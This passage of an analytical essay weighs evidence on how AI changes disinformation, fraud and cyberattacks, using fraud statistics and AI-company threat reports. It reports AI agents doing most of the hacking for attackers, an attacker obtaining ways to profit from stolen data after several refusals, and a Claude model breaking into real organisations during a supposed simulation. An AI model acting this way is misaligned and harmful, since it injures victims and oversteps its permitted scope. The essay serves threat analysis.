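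### Accounts, readers and AI agents

The same person would still need 13,000 accounts, and Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. Writing was probably also a small part of the job in the most famous Russian operation. During the 2016 US election, a team of 400 people at the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, or about two and a half per person, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. At Musser's slowest rate, two and a half tweets take half an hour to write. Some of the pieces were blog posts and memes, which take longer than a tweet, and some of the staff may have had other duties.

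Getting real people to pass the content on is harder still. Meta described the Russian campaign Doppelganger, whose operators experimented with AI, as the largest and most persistent covert operation from Russia since 2017, although CyberScoop reports that Meta's analysts saw little sign of real users spreading the campaign's fake news outlets. Meta benefits from saying so, but other propagandists also seem to lack readers. The people behind Operation Overload, another pro-Russian campaign, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, email their own fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and ask them to investigate, and a debunking still puts the fake in front of an audience.

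AI agents could take over much of the work of running accounts. If each account needs ten minutes of attention a week, thirteen thousand accounts would need about 54 full-time workers, and software could replace nearly all of them. Small groups that could never have paid those wages could then run networks this large, which would be a change in kind. Agents can also remove clues that platforms rely on. Investigators have often caught networks because many accounts posted identical text or made mistakes typical of foreign speakers, but a model can reword one message thousands of times in fluent English. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* notes that repetition alone makes people more inclined to believe a claim.

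If every side has agents running a million accounts, those accounts still compete for the same limited attention, as Kapoor and Narayanan argued about fakes. Private conversation may be an exception, since it doesn't depend on a post going viral. Gressel and colleagues found that people who chatted with an AI for a week trusted it more than they trusted a human partner, and an agent could befriend voters one at a time in the same way. Wack and colleagues found that AI was no more persuasive, but they tested single articles, so their result is weak evidence about an agent that has befriended a voter for several months.

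For public posts, the main remaining obstacle is the platform, which can close accounts faster than their owners replace them. If a platform removes 65% of a network, the owner has to open about 37,000 accounts to keep 13,000, but this is an obstacle only if opening each account takes money or effort. The platform also has to be willing to remove the accounts. Bluesky had suspended 65% of Operation Overload's fake accounts, while X, according to the researchers who tracked the campaign, had done very little.

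## Email traffic and fraud complaints

If AI has made scams cheaper, people should be getting more scam messages, more people should be losing money, or each victim should be losing more. These can change separately. If a filter catches all the extra messages, there are no extra victims. If a gang turns to poorer people, it may rob many more of them but steal about the same total amount. Herley's models suggest that attempts should rise the most, and that the number of victims should rise only until it reaches some other limit, such as a shortage of money mules.

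### How much spam AI writes

In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025), Hao, Tran and colleagues studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda, which sells email filters, caught between February 2022 and April 2025. They estimated that by April 2025 AI wrote at least 51% of the spam and at least 14% of the emails used for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss, colleague or supplier to get a payment.

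Nobody can know for certain whether AI wrote a particular email, so the researchers estimated how often detectors make mistakes. They assumed that people wrote nearly all emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and used the share of those emails that a detector flagged as AI as its false alarm rate. To measure how many AI emails a detector misses, they had language models write a varied set of malicious emails. All three detectors they tested found a steady rise in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release. The 51% and 14% come from the most precise of the three.

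A detector with few false alarms tends to underestimate the share of emails written by AI. If AI wrote 500 of 1,000 emails, a detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 405, suggesting a share of about 40% instead of 50%. The estimate could be too high if people have started to write more like chatbots since 2022, because the researchers measured false alarms on older emails. CybersecAsia's *Fraudsters and cybercriminals tap AI for more sophisticated spam and BEC attacks* (2025) points out that the emails come from one company, and the spam from English-speaking countries. The data also leaves out emails that got past the filters, so the estimate would be too low if AI emails got past more often.

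AI's share of business email compromise is lower and has grown more slowly. Smarter MSP, a trade site that reprinted Barracuda's account, attributes this to the precision of these attacks. The cost figures from the phishing trials are consistent with that explanation, since AI was worth its cost mainly when there were many targets.

Hao and colleagues found that attackers mostly used AI to polish their emails and to produce several versions of the same message. Hao told Columbia Engineering that this meant fewer typos and grammar mistakes rather than new strategies. Spammers already had software that varied their messages in 2008, so the better wording from AI is a change in degree.

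The 51% figure also doesn't measure changes in the volume of spam. If spammers replaced ten million template emails with ten million AI emails, AI's share would go from 0 to 100%, but the number of messages would stay the same. Asaf Cidon, one of Hao's co-authors, told TechRepublic that AI-generated spam was no cause for concern as long as it was only text.

Other figures for AI's share of malicious email are higher. *SoK* (2025), a review of AI-written phishing, repeats an estimate from KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, that AI's share of phishing emails is 82%. An estimate like this can be too high if the detector often mistakes human writing for AI writing, and KnowBe4 benefits if its customers worry about phishing. A newer figure measures the type of email, not whether AI wrote it. According to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026),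 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025 were "conversational", meaning that they asked for a reply or some routine action and often had no link or attachment. Cheap AI replies should suit this kind of fraud, but one year's figure doesn't show whether it is growing.

### Attempts, victims and average losses

The best figures for separating attempts from victims come from British banks. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banking trade body, counts only cases in which somebody lost money. In 2025, banks recorded 248,070 cases of "authorised" fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money. That was 7% more than in 2024. The average loss rose 11% to about £2,320, and total losses rose 19% to £576 million.

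Scam attempts rose far more. BioCatch, a fraud-detection company that wrote one of the report's forewords, counted 62% more of them in 2025 at nine British financial institutions, along with 16% more money-mule activity. If these figures are right, most of the extra attempts failed, as we would expect if something other than the cost of an attempt limits the number of victims. But BioCatch may have got better at spotting attempts, and its nine institutions are only some of those that report to UK Finance.

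The table compares 2025 with 2024 for several crimes. The American figures are from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

| Crime | Cases or complaints | Average loss | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK card fraud | +11% | −9% | 0% |
| UK investment scams | +26% | +11% | +40% |
| UK romance scams | +22% | +1% | +23% |
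| UK fraud by posing as a company's chief executive | −29% | −34% | −53% |
| US investment fraud | +52% | −14% | +32% |
| US romance and confidence fraud | +29% | +7% | +38% |
| US business email compromise | +16% | −5% | +10% |

Scams that depend on long conversations have grown quickly, and Gressel and colleagues' experiment suggests that AI would help most with these. Fraud that depends on a convincing email has fallen or barely grown, even though the phishing trials found that AI could write one for a few cents. British cases of chief-executive fraud fell from 461 in 2021 to 197 in 2025. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell from about 299,000 in 2023 to 192,000 in 2025. Losses to business email compromise rose 3% from 2023 to 2025, less than inflation.

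British romance scams come closest to what the models predict. Between 2021 and 2025, cases nearly doubled from 3,270 to 6,335, while the average loss fell by about a third, from roughly £9,400 to £6,200. We would expect this if conversations had become cheap enough for scammers to keep talking to people with less money. The harm would then have changed in kind, because those people would be new victims.

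Another explanation is that people who had lost small sums had more reason to report the fraud after October 2024, when a regulator began to require British banks to refund many victims of authorised fraud. This can't be the full explanation, because the average loss had already fallen to about £6,100 in 2024, and the rule applied only in the last three months of that year. But banks were already refunding many victims voluntarily before the rule, and the figures don't include the victims' incomes.

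### Other reasons for losses to rise

Americans reported losses of $4.2 billion to the FBI in 2020, $10.3 billion in 2022 and $20.9 billion in 2025. Losses grew about 57% a year in the two years before chatbots became widely available and about 27% a year in the three years after. If AI had been the main cause, we would expect faster growth after chatbots arrived. The early growth may have been unusual, though, since it coincided with the pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom.

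Most of the increase in total losses came from larger losses rather than more complaints. Complaints rose by 27% between 2020 and 2025, while the average loss roughly quadrupled, from about $5,300 to $20,699. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same period, so inflation explains little of the rise in the average loss.

Cryptocurrency probably explains more. It featured in complaints worth $11.4 billion in 2025, over half of all reported losses. Banks can sometimes stop a transfer in time. The FBI asked them to freeze the money in 3,900 thefts that year, and they saved $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. Cryptocurrency payments are harder to reverse, so a scammer who persuades victims to use them can keep more of the money without using any AI.

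Scam compounds are another cause. The FBI says the Southeast Asian gangs behind them run most of the cryptocurrency investment scams that cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. A gang that brings in more workers can hold more conversations with or without AI. Gressel and colleagues found that many of these workers use ChatGPT, so some of the growth may come from AI, but the effects of AI and added workers can't be separated in national totals.

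Much of this fraud also does not involve email. The scammers usually make contact by text message, social media, advertisements or dating apps and then move the victim to a messaging app. In a sample of British authorised fraud from 2025, 66% of cases began online, 17% by phone or text and 1% by email, though the email cases accounted for 7% of the money lost. The growth of AI in spam, which researchers have measured most carefully, is therefore relevant to only a small part of these losses.

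Changes in reporting can also look like changes in crime. Phishing complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 and over rose 17-fold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while complaints from everyone else fell by half. It is more likely that older people started reporting phishing more often, or that more people started giving their age on the form, than that phishers changed their targets that much in two years.

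### Who decides that a fraud involved AI

The FBI first counted AI-related complaints in 2025, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. It recorded 22,364 of them, or 2.2% of all complaints. They accounted for $893 million in losses, or 4.3% of total losses. The FBI describes them as complaints "reporting AI-related information", which suggests that the label depends largely on what victims noticed and thought to mention.

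Victims often can't tell that AI wrote a fraudulent email. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, or about 0.5%, were labeled as involving AI, while Hao and colleagues estimated that AI wrote at least 14% of such emails. Part of the gap may be because the emails that fool people differ from those that filters catch. But a clerk who receives a fluent email that appears to come from the boss has no reason to suspect that AI wrote it, since bosses usually write fluently.

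For this reason SecureWorld (2026), a security news site, calls the $893 million a floor rather than a ceiling.

The total may also be too high, because it includes $632 million from investment fraud. Some investment scams, including several in INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), promote fake AI trading platforms. Someone who lost money on one might well mention AI in a complaint even if the scammers had not used it.

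The FBI also notes that losses to all investment fraud were above $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap between $632 million and $8 billion would also exist if most of the scammers hadn't used AI.

British banks don't count fraud cases that involve AI, but a statement in the press release for UK Finance's (2026) report lists AI among the advances that criminals are exploiting to drive a surge in authorised fraud.

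An August press release from INTERPOL, the international police organisation, says that AI is "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa" (INTERPOL, 2026). The figure comes from a survey of 49 African countries, of which 36 replied. Asked how often they saw AI in cybercrime cases, 47% answered "occasionally" and 8% "frequently". INTERPOL added these together, so the 55% is the share of responding countries that gave either answer, not the share of cybercrimes that involved AI.

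Seventeen countries out of 36 is 47% and three out of 36 is 8%, so the 55% is almost certainly the share of countries that see AI at least occasionally, not the share of crimes that involve it. A police force that saw AI in one case in 50 could truthfully answer "occasionally". If 20 countries saw it that often, the other 16 never did, and all had the same number of cases, AI would feature in about 1% of cybercrime. The true share is probably higher, but it can't be worked out from the survey. INTERPOL says that most frontline officers have no training in recognising AI-generated content, so many respondents may not have known the share either.

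INTERPOL also reports that losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, while the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. The average loss stayed at about $5,500. INTERPOL attributes the extra victims mainly to AI-assisted scams, stolen passwords and automated deception. But in 2025 police broke up a single network in Zambia that had taken $300 million from 60,000 people. If the 2025 total includes that network, the network accounts for the entire rise in losses.

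### How a few answers can dominate an estimate

Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley's *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) shows how easily a single answer can distort a survey's estimate of national losses. If 1,000 people stand in for 200 million adults, each answer counts 200,000 times. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate, and one who claims $7,500 adds $1.5 billion.

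Errors in surveys of cybercrime losses don't cancel out, because losses can't be negative and a person who lost nothing can only err upwards. Florêncio and Herley compared this with surveys about sex, in which men report far more female partners than women report male ones. The two averages should match in a population with equal numbers of men and women, and a few men who exaggerate greatly can account for much of the gap. Cybercrime surveys are even more easily distorted, because most people have lost nothing and the estimate depends on the few who report a loss.

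The FBI adds up the losses people report without scaling them up, so a false claim of $50,000 adds only $50,000 to the total. Large claims can still distort the smaller categories. In 2025, AI-related complaints made up under 3% of complaints about counterfeiting and copyright but 38% of the losses. There were 63 of them, with losses of $10.1 million, so one or two big claims may explain most of that amount.

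The Consumer Federation of America scaled up the FBI's figures to estimate that online crime cost Americans $148 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both estimates, and the Federation's estimate for cryptocurrency, are about 7.1 times what the FBI recorded. The Federation seems to have multiplied everything by the same number, so its AI estimate adds no information about AI. This method also works only if people who lost $200 are as likely to complain as people who lost $200,000. If people with large losses complain more often, the result is much too high.

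### The Arup video call

In some cases the criminals clearly used AI. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million), and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

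The employee was the only real person on the call. According to Hong Kong police, the fraudsters had faked the others in advance, using publicly available video and audio. The fake executives gave instructions and hardly interacted with the employee, so the fraudsters didn't need software that could hold a live conversation.

The case shows that forged faces and voices can convince an employee who was already suspicious. Seeing several familiar colleagues on a call used to be good evidence that a request was genuine, because a gang could hardly hire actors who looked and sounded like them. Here, AI made possible a deception that even skilled people could not have carried out before.

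One case can't show how often this works, since companies have little reason to publicise failed attempts. It also doesn't show that a lower price mattered. With $25 million at stake, a gang with a 1% chance of success could spend almost $250,000 on an attempt and still expect a profit, so this attack would have been worthwhile even with expensive forgeries. Smaller companies would be worth attacking only if a fake call cost very little, so a fall in price would matter more to them.

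If many gangs had copied the Arup fraud, we might expect chief-executive fraud in Britain to have risen, but cases fell by about a third in 2024 and by another 29% in 2025. Still, one theft of that size would have nearly doubled the $30 million in losses reported to the FBI in 2025 in 135 AI-related complaints about business email compromise.

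## Company and incident records of who now carries out cyberattacks

The victim of a break-in can rarely tell whether the attacker used AI, but the company that runs the AI model often can, because it has the attacker's requests. Investigators have also recovered requests from computers that attackers left exposed. These records show what an attacker knew and what he had to ask for, so they help in judging whether AI has brought new people into crime, which can't be determined from complaint statistics.

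### The accounts that Anthropic banned

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for hacking with its Claude models. They matched a summary of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use at each stage of an attack.

The median account used Claude for 16 of these techniques. About two-thirds of accounts used it to write malicious software, and 84% used it to avoid detection. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had already entered. Most of these attackers therefore used AI to prepare, and either did the later stages without it or never reached them.

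Sixteen techniques is less than it sounds, because a single program that hides itself, collects files and disables antivirus software would count as three. Guru and colleagues suggest that such breadth might have been a sign of a well-funded operation five years ago, but they give no figure from that time.

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up ratings for the attacker's threat profile (including technical skill), the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation (0.28 squared). According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

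If these figures are right, a lack of skill no longer stops people from attempting most parts of an attack. But Anthropic seems to have judged skill largely from what people did on their accounts, so an expert who types short orders may look like a novice. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so a novice who asked two poor questions and gave up probably isn't among the 832. Leaving out the least successful novices makes the remaining ones look more like experts.

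The share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. This doesn't show that the number of dangerous attackers rose, because the share would also rise if Anthropic analysed fewer minor cases. For example, 132 accounts at medium risk or higher would make up 33% of 400 analysed accounts, but 56% of 236.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also found that attackers were using Claude more for work inside networks and less for phishing, which suggests that behaviour did change. But Claude became more capable during the year, so the same people could have got further with it without becoming more skilled.

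### Familiar malware

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 security incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins, supplied the data. Verizon also looked at how attackers used AI, and found that the median attacker used it for 15 techniques. When attackers used AI to help write malware, the techniques were mostly well known, and a median of 55 existing programs did the same job. Under 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. According to Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*, Verizon judged that AI's main effect "is currently operational", meaning that it automates and scales up attacks that defenders already know how to detect.

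Verizon's and Anthropic's findings draw on largely the same accounts, so the medians of 15 and 16 are one piece of evidence rather than two. Verizon lists Guru and Klein among its research partners, and Anthropic says that some of its results appeared in Verizon's report. Verizon's comparison with existing malware used 9,897 observations, while Guru and colleagues had 13,873, so Verizon probably worked from an earlier part of the same data. Neither study covers the strongest models of 2026. Verizon acknowledges in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that its data predate them.

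Counting similar programs shows whether malware is new, but not whether the attacker is new to crime. For example, a student who gets a model to write a password stealer much like 55 others may be committing his first crime.

The finding supports the claim that existing defences will keep working, since security software has already dealt with many similar programs. But this support is limited, because attackers may keep the same technique while changing the copies of their malware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Russian spies whose AI agents checked whether security products had recognised their malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it.

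Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. That figure covers all flaws, whoever found them, but CGTN (2026) and Devdiscourse overstated the finding by reporting that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had overtaken stolen passwords as a cause of data breaches. AI may have helped attackers use flaws faster, but organisations were also slower to fix them that year. The share of breaches that began with stolen log-in details fell from 22% to 13%, partly because Verizon changed its categories. Without that change, the share would have been 16%.

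### Attackers with little skill

In June 2026, Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reported the clearest case of a new attacker. A man had copied AI agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI onto someone else's server. The owner found them and gave the man's files to researchers at OALABS, who recovered more than 1,000 sessions with the agents. The man typed short, vague instructions, and the agents studied the targets, found weaknesses and wrote the code to get in. The researchers concluded that the agents had done most of the technical work he seemed unable to do himself.

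He got into at least 14 companies, but the researchers found no sign that he made any money. Claude estimated what the stolen data might be worth, and after several refusals he obtained a list of ways to profit from it. Either he never tried them or knowing them wasn't enough. AI made it easier for him to break in, but it didn't give him buyers for the data or a way to collect a ransom. The bottleneck models would predict this for a newcomer.

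The man also seems to have paid nothing for his main tool. The copy of Claude he used had belonged to a software developer, and he had stolen others. Anthropic describes a political activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access to AI. Tests that estimate the cost of hacking assume that attackers pay the list price. For an attacker who steals access, falling AI prices matter less than more capable models.

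Several of the other cases involve Japanese teenagers. According to Jiji Press's *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025), police accused a high school student from Osaka of taking about 7.25 million membership records from a chain of internet cafes, using a program he had made with ChatGPT. Police had not confirmed any misuse of the records. The Tokyo Reporter's *Tokyo teen accused of using ChatGPT in cyberattack* (2026) reports that police arrested an 18-year-old company employee in July 2026 over his alleged role in the same attack. The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* covers a 15-year-old accused of cancelling more than 46,000 people's subscriptions, also using a program made with ChatGPT.

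The figure of seven million records depends mostly on how many members the company had and how badly it protected their data. Teenagers broke into computers with tools written by others long before ChatGPT, and it is unclear from the police accounts what these boys could have done without it. The 15-year-old seems to have had some skill already, since police say he found the flaw himself by studying the service's network traffic. He then had ChatGPT write the program. As far as anyone has reported, his alleged attack earned him nothing, so a model based on profit would not have predicted it.

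OECD's *Thai Fugitive Uses AI Chatbots to Learn Hacking, Commits Cybercrimes* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a 26-year-old man already wanted by the police who reportedly taught himself to hack with chatbots, tried to delete his own arrest warrants, and then broke into a gaming website, causing losses of about $6,000. People who already commit crimes may be a larger source of new hackers than people who have never broken the law, because they have fewer scruples and less to lose.

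### How much skill still matters

Anthropic's weak correlation suggests that skill hardly matters any more, but *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by security researchers at the networking company Cisco's Talos group, concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely decides how much he gets out of AI. The researchers studied logs of attackers' requests that the attackers had accidentally left online. Novices ended up with programs that technically worked but did little, and that they couldn't improve, while experts built tools that surprised the researchers.

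One of the novices wanted a program for denial-of-service attacks. He didn't understand programming, but he seemed to control almost 2,000 internet-connected televisions that could send the traffic. The model wrote a basic version, which he then struggled to get fixed. AI added little to the harm he could do, because he could have rented similar attacks cheaply from a booter service, but it may have given him something to sell.

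Another person had long experience of bulk email and understood how email providers limit senders and how to tell which addresses were still in use, but he was a weak programmer. He often told the model only what he wanted, and it built him a system designed to handle tens of millions of addresses. The system broke down repeatedly, and much of the work was fixing the model's mistakes. Gmail eventually started limiting his messages because of a fault that nobody had fixed.

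This man had half of the skills he needed and used AI for the other half, so he was neither a skilled criminal saving time nor a complete beginner. People like him presumably far outnumber those who can do everything, and they already know enough about the business to profit once AI supplies the missing skills. Most of the attackers AI adds who can make money may come from this group.

The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. Guru and colleagues counted the techniques that people used AI for and rated how worrying this was, and they say their score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The Cisco researchers looked at how well the finished tools worked. If novices attempt nearly as many steps as experts but fail at more of them, skill will correlate weakly with the number of steps attempted and strongly with the results. The results matter more to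 victims, but the number of attempts also matters to the people who have to investigate each one.

The Cisco study is likely to over-represent novices, because people who leave their logs open to the internet are careless, and careless people are probably less skilled than the average attacker. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers mostly used closed models, but the researchers had collected the hackers' files from machines running tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which mostly use closed models. Attackers who ran an open-weight model on their own computers were much less likely to be included.

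### Groups that were already skilled

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers chose about thirty targets, including companies and government agencies, and built a system in which Claude did most of the hacking with occasional direction from a person. They succeeded in only a few cases. Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Unlike those accounts, the group had built software around the model to run the stages of an attack one after another.

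This was a change in degree. A state's intelligence service already had people who could attack government agencies, and AI let a few of them work on many targets at once. The kind of harm would change if the service began to spy on organisations that had never been worth an operator's time, but thirty targets are too few to show whether that has happened.

Anthropic's later report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its examples fit that heading only partly:

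- A Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about fifty organisations included two undergraduates. Both were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company and was being interviewed for a hacking job.
- Several data thieves seemed to belong to ShinyHunters, a collective already known for large thefts and extortion.
- The political activist worked alone. He targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. But he had also built his own scanning software, so he may have been a capable programmer before he started.

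These cases are better evidence that attackers need fewer people than that they need less skill. Needing fewer people can still change the kind of harm. One attacker was a lone activist with a programmer's skills, who previously could not have done the work of a team for a month. He attacked for political reasons, so none of the limits on profit-seekers applied to him.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. All the hacking cases involved its ordinary models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, which have stricter safeguards. This may mean that the safeguards work, or that some misuse went unnoticed.

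At least one incident had no human attacker. Anthropic had told Claude that a test was a simulation, but the model had real internet access by mistake and broke into real organisations during the test.

### Attackers missing from the records

AI companies can ban only the people they catch. They may never notice someone who uses a chatbot once to fix a program, or who hides a malicious request among ordinary work. Attackers who switch to open-weight models disappear from the companies' records, and the most careful attackers are presumably the most likely to switch. A drop in the number of banned accounts could therefore mean either that crime has fallen or that criminals are using models the companies don't monitor.

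Better detection creates the opposite problem. If a company caught one attacker in ten last year and catches one in five this year, its bans double even if the number of attackers stays the same. To correct for this, the company would have to run its current detection methods on a sample of old accounts and report how many more attackers they would have caught.

The companies also decide what to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI want to show that they catch criminals, and Cisco and Verizon sell security services, so all four have some reason to emphasise the threat. The two AI companies also have a reason to play it down, because the criminals were their customers. The OALABS case is useful partly because neither AI company chose to reveal it.

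### "AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks"

In October 2026 CBS News ran the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026), but according to the article's first sentence, 84% is the share of surveyed victims that criminals attacked using AI. The figure comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) by Semperis, which sells protection for the systems that control who can log in to a company's network. Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to Pogorelec's *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (2026).

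The share of organisations that have seen AI used in an attack can be much higher than the share of attacks that used AI, because 69% of the organisations had suffered more than one successful attack in the previous year. For example, if every organisation had suffered five attacks, and 84% of organisations had seen AI in just one and the rest in none, AI would have featured in only 17% of attacks.

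The definition is also very broad. On its website, Semperis describes the 84% as attacks that "weaponized AI in some way", which could include a phishing email polished with a chatbot. It also reports that 40% of respondents said they were victims of an "AI-based ransomware attack", and 44% said that attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. These two figures add up to exactly 84%. That may be a coincidence, but if Semperis added them together, as INTERPOL did with "occasionally" and "frequently", then more than half of the 84% consists of attacks on the victim's AI, which an attacker can carry out without using AI.

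The survey also relied on staff reports, and nobody independently examined the attacks. Locked files look the same whether a person or a model wrote the program that locked them. Some other reported rates are surprisingly high. Twenty-three percent of respondents reported "swatting", a false emergency call made to send armed police to someone's home, and 19% reported that attackers had physically broken in. These organisations may have faced unusually violent attackers, or some respondents may have answered yes too readily.

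Other surveys used different questions and got different results. Proofpoint, which published the *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), also sells security products. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) describes IBM's annual study of data breaches, which covers more than ransomware.

| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Semperis | Attacks that used AI "in some way" | 84% |
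| Proofpoint | Ransomware victims who said AI had made the attack more effective | 65% |
| Semperis | Victims of an "AI-based ransomware attack" | 40% |
| IBM, in Security Management | Data breaches in which attackers used AI | 25% |

IBM's figure rose by 56% in a year, from about 16% to about 25%. If IBM asked the same question both times, this increase is more informative than any of the levels, although part of it may be due to victims becoming quicker to suspect AI.

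Even if the 84% figure were reliable, it would show only that ransomware gangs use AI, not that the number of gangs has grown or that any attack would have failed without AI.

### Whether victims are getting smaller

Carlini and colleagues predicted that cheaper attacks would reach people and organisations that weren't worth attacking before. The evidence for this in ransomware is weak. Verizon found that ransomware's share of all breaches rose from 44% to 48%, while the median ransom paid fell from $150,000 to $139,875. We would expect both changes if gangs had turned to smaller companies, which can afford less. But the median ransom fell only 7%, and victims may have bargained harder or kept better backups.

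These figures are hard to interpret. The share of victims who paid a ransom was 31% in Verizon's data, 59% in the Semperis survey and 54% in Proofpoint's. Verizon collects some of its cases in bulk from public extortion campaigns, and gangs usually publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, so its data probably overcounts refusals. A median ransom calculated from the minority who paid may not reflect the size of the typical victim.

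The number of ransomware gangs may also be growing. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) summarises more than 800 incidents that the security firm S-RM handled in 2025, and describes ransomware as expanding and splitting into more groups. Small new gangs might well prefer smaller victims. But S-RM's findings don't link these changes to AI, and police action against a few large gangs could also scatter their members into new ones.

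Small organisations can become victims without anyone choosing them. Verizon found that 48% of breaches involved a third party such as a supplier, a 60% increase in a year. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Each additional customer took the attacker almost no extra effort, so it was worth including even small firms with little to steal. Criminals carried out scalable attacks of this kind through suppliers before AI, but AI also lets them tailor their demands to each victim, as Carlini and colleagues expected.

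To find out whether ransomware victims are getting smaller, researchers would need several years of records showing how many employees each victim had and whether the attackers broke in directly or through a supplier. An insurer may be the best source, because it also knows the size of the customers that nobody attacked. If twice as many small companies buy its insurance, it will probably have more small victims among its customers, even if each small company's risk stays the same.

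## What more attempts cost defenders

A failed attack still makes work for defenders, who may have to run the filter that stopped it, read the alert it set off, or repair the weakness it exposed. When cheaper attacks lead to more attempts, this work can grow even if no more of them succeed. Some defences can absorb a millionfold rise in attempts with modest extra effort, while others break down if even one more report arrives each week than they can handle.

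### Layers of defence

Companies rarely rely on a single defence. An intruder may have to get past a password, a firewall, antivirus software and limits on what each employee's account can do. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) calculated how many such layers an organisation would need if AI made attacks far more numerous.

Older automated attacks gain little from repetition. Every copy of a worm, a program that spreads by itself, tries the same trick, so a computer that stops one copy will stop them all. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, assumed instead that AI agents would each try something different. Suppose a company has n layers, each of which fails to stop an attempt with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is

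1 − (1 − p^n)^N

An attempt succeeds only if every layer fails, which has probability p^n. The defence stops a single attempt with probability 1 − p^n, and all N attempts with probability (1 − p^n)^N.

Lohn's main example uses quite weak layers that each fail 43% of the time. The table gives the chance of at least one break-in.

| Layers | 5 attempts | 5,000 attempts | 5 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
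| 2 | 64% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 66% | Almost 100% |
| 27 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 0.06% |

A company with ten layers of defense can withstand a million times as many attempts by adding 17 more layers, because each extra layer stops more than half of the attempts that reach it. If a company has only two layers, at least one of the first five attempts will probably get through.

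Defenders are worse off if attackers learn from their failures. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until he beats the first layer, remembers how he did it, and moves on to the next. He then fails about 1.3 times per layer on average, so he gets through ten layers after about 13 failures and 27 layers after about 36. Without learning, he would need about 4,600 attempts to get through ten layers and about eight billion to get through 27.

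Layers help against this attacker mainly by giving the company more chances to notice him. He gets through ten layers undetected about half the time if the company notices 5% of his failures, and about one time in 20 if it notices 20%.

Lohn also considers 100,000 attackers who all learn. They face 15 layers that each take about 20 tries to break, and the company notices 5% of the tries. The chance that any of them gets through undetected is just under 5%. Doubling the number of layers, the tries needed per layer or the detection rate would cut it to roughly one in 100 million. But with seven layers instead of 15, or a detection rate of 2.5% instead of 5%, a break-in is almost certain.

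In this model, the company notices the same share of attempts however many there are, but real detection depends on people or software looking at alerts. If the staff can look at 100 alerts a day and 1,000 arrive, they will miss nine in ten real attacks unless something helps them choose which alerts to check. Lohn thinks AI could help, since a company that can check false alarms with little effort can set more sensitive alerts.

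### Organisations with few layers

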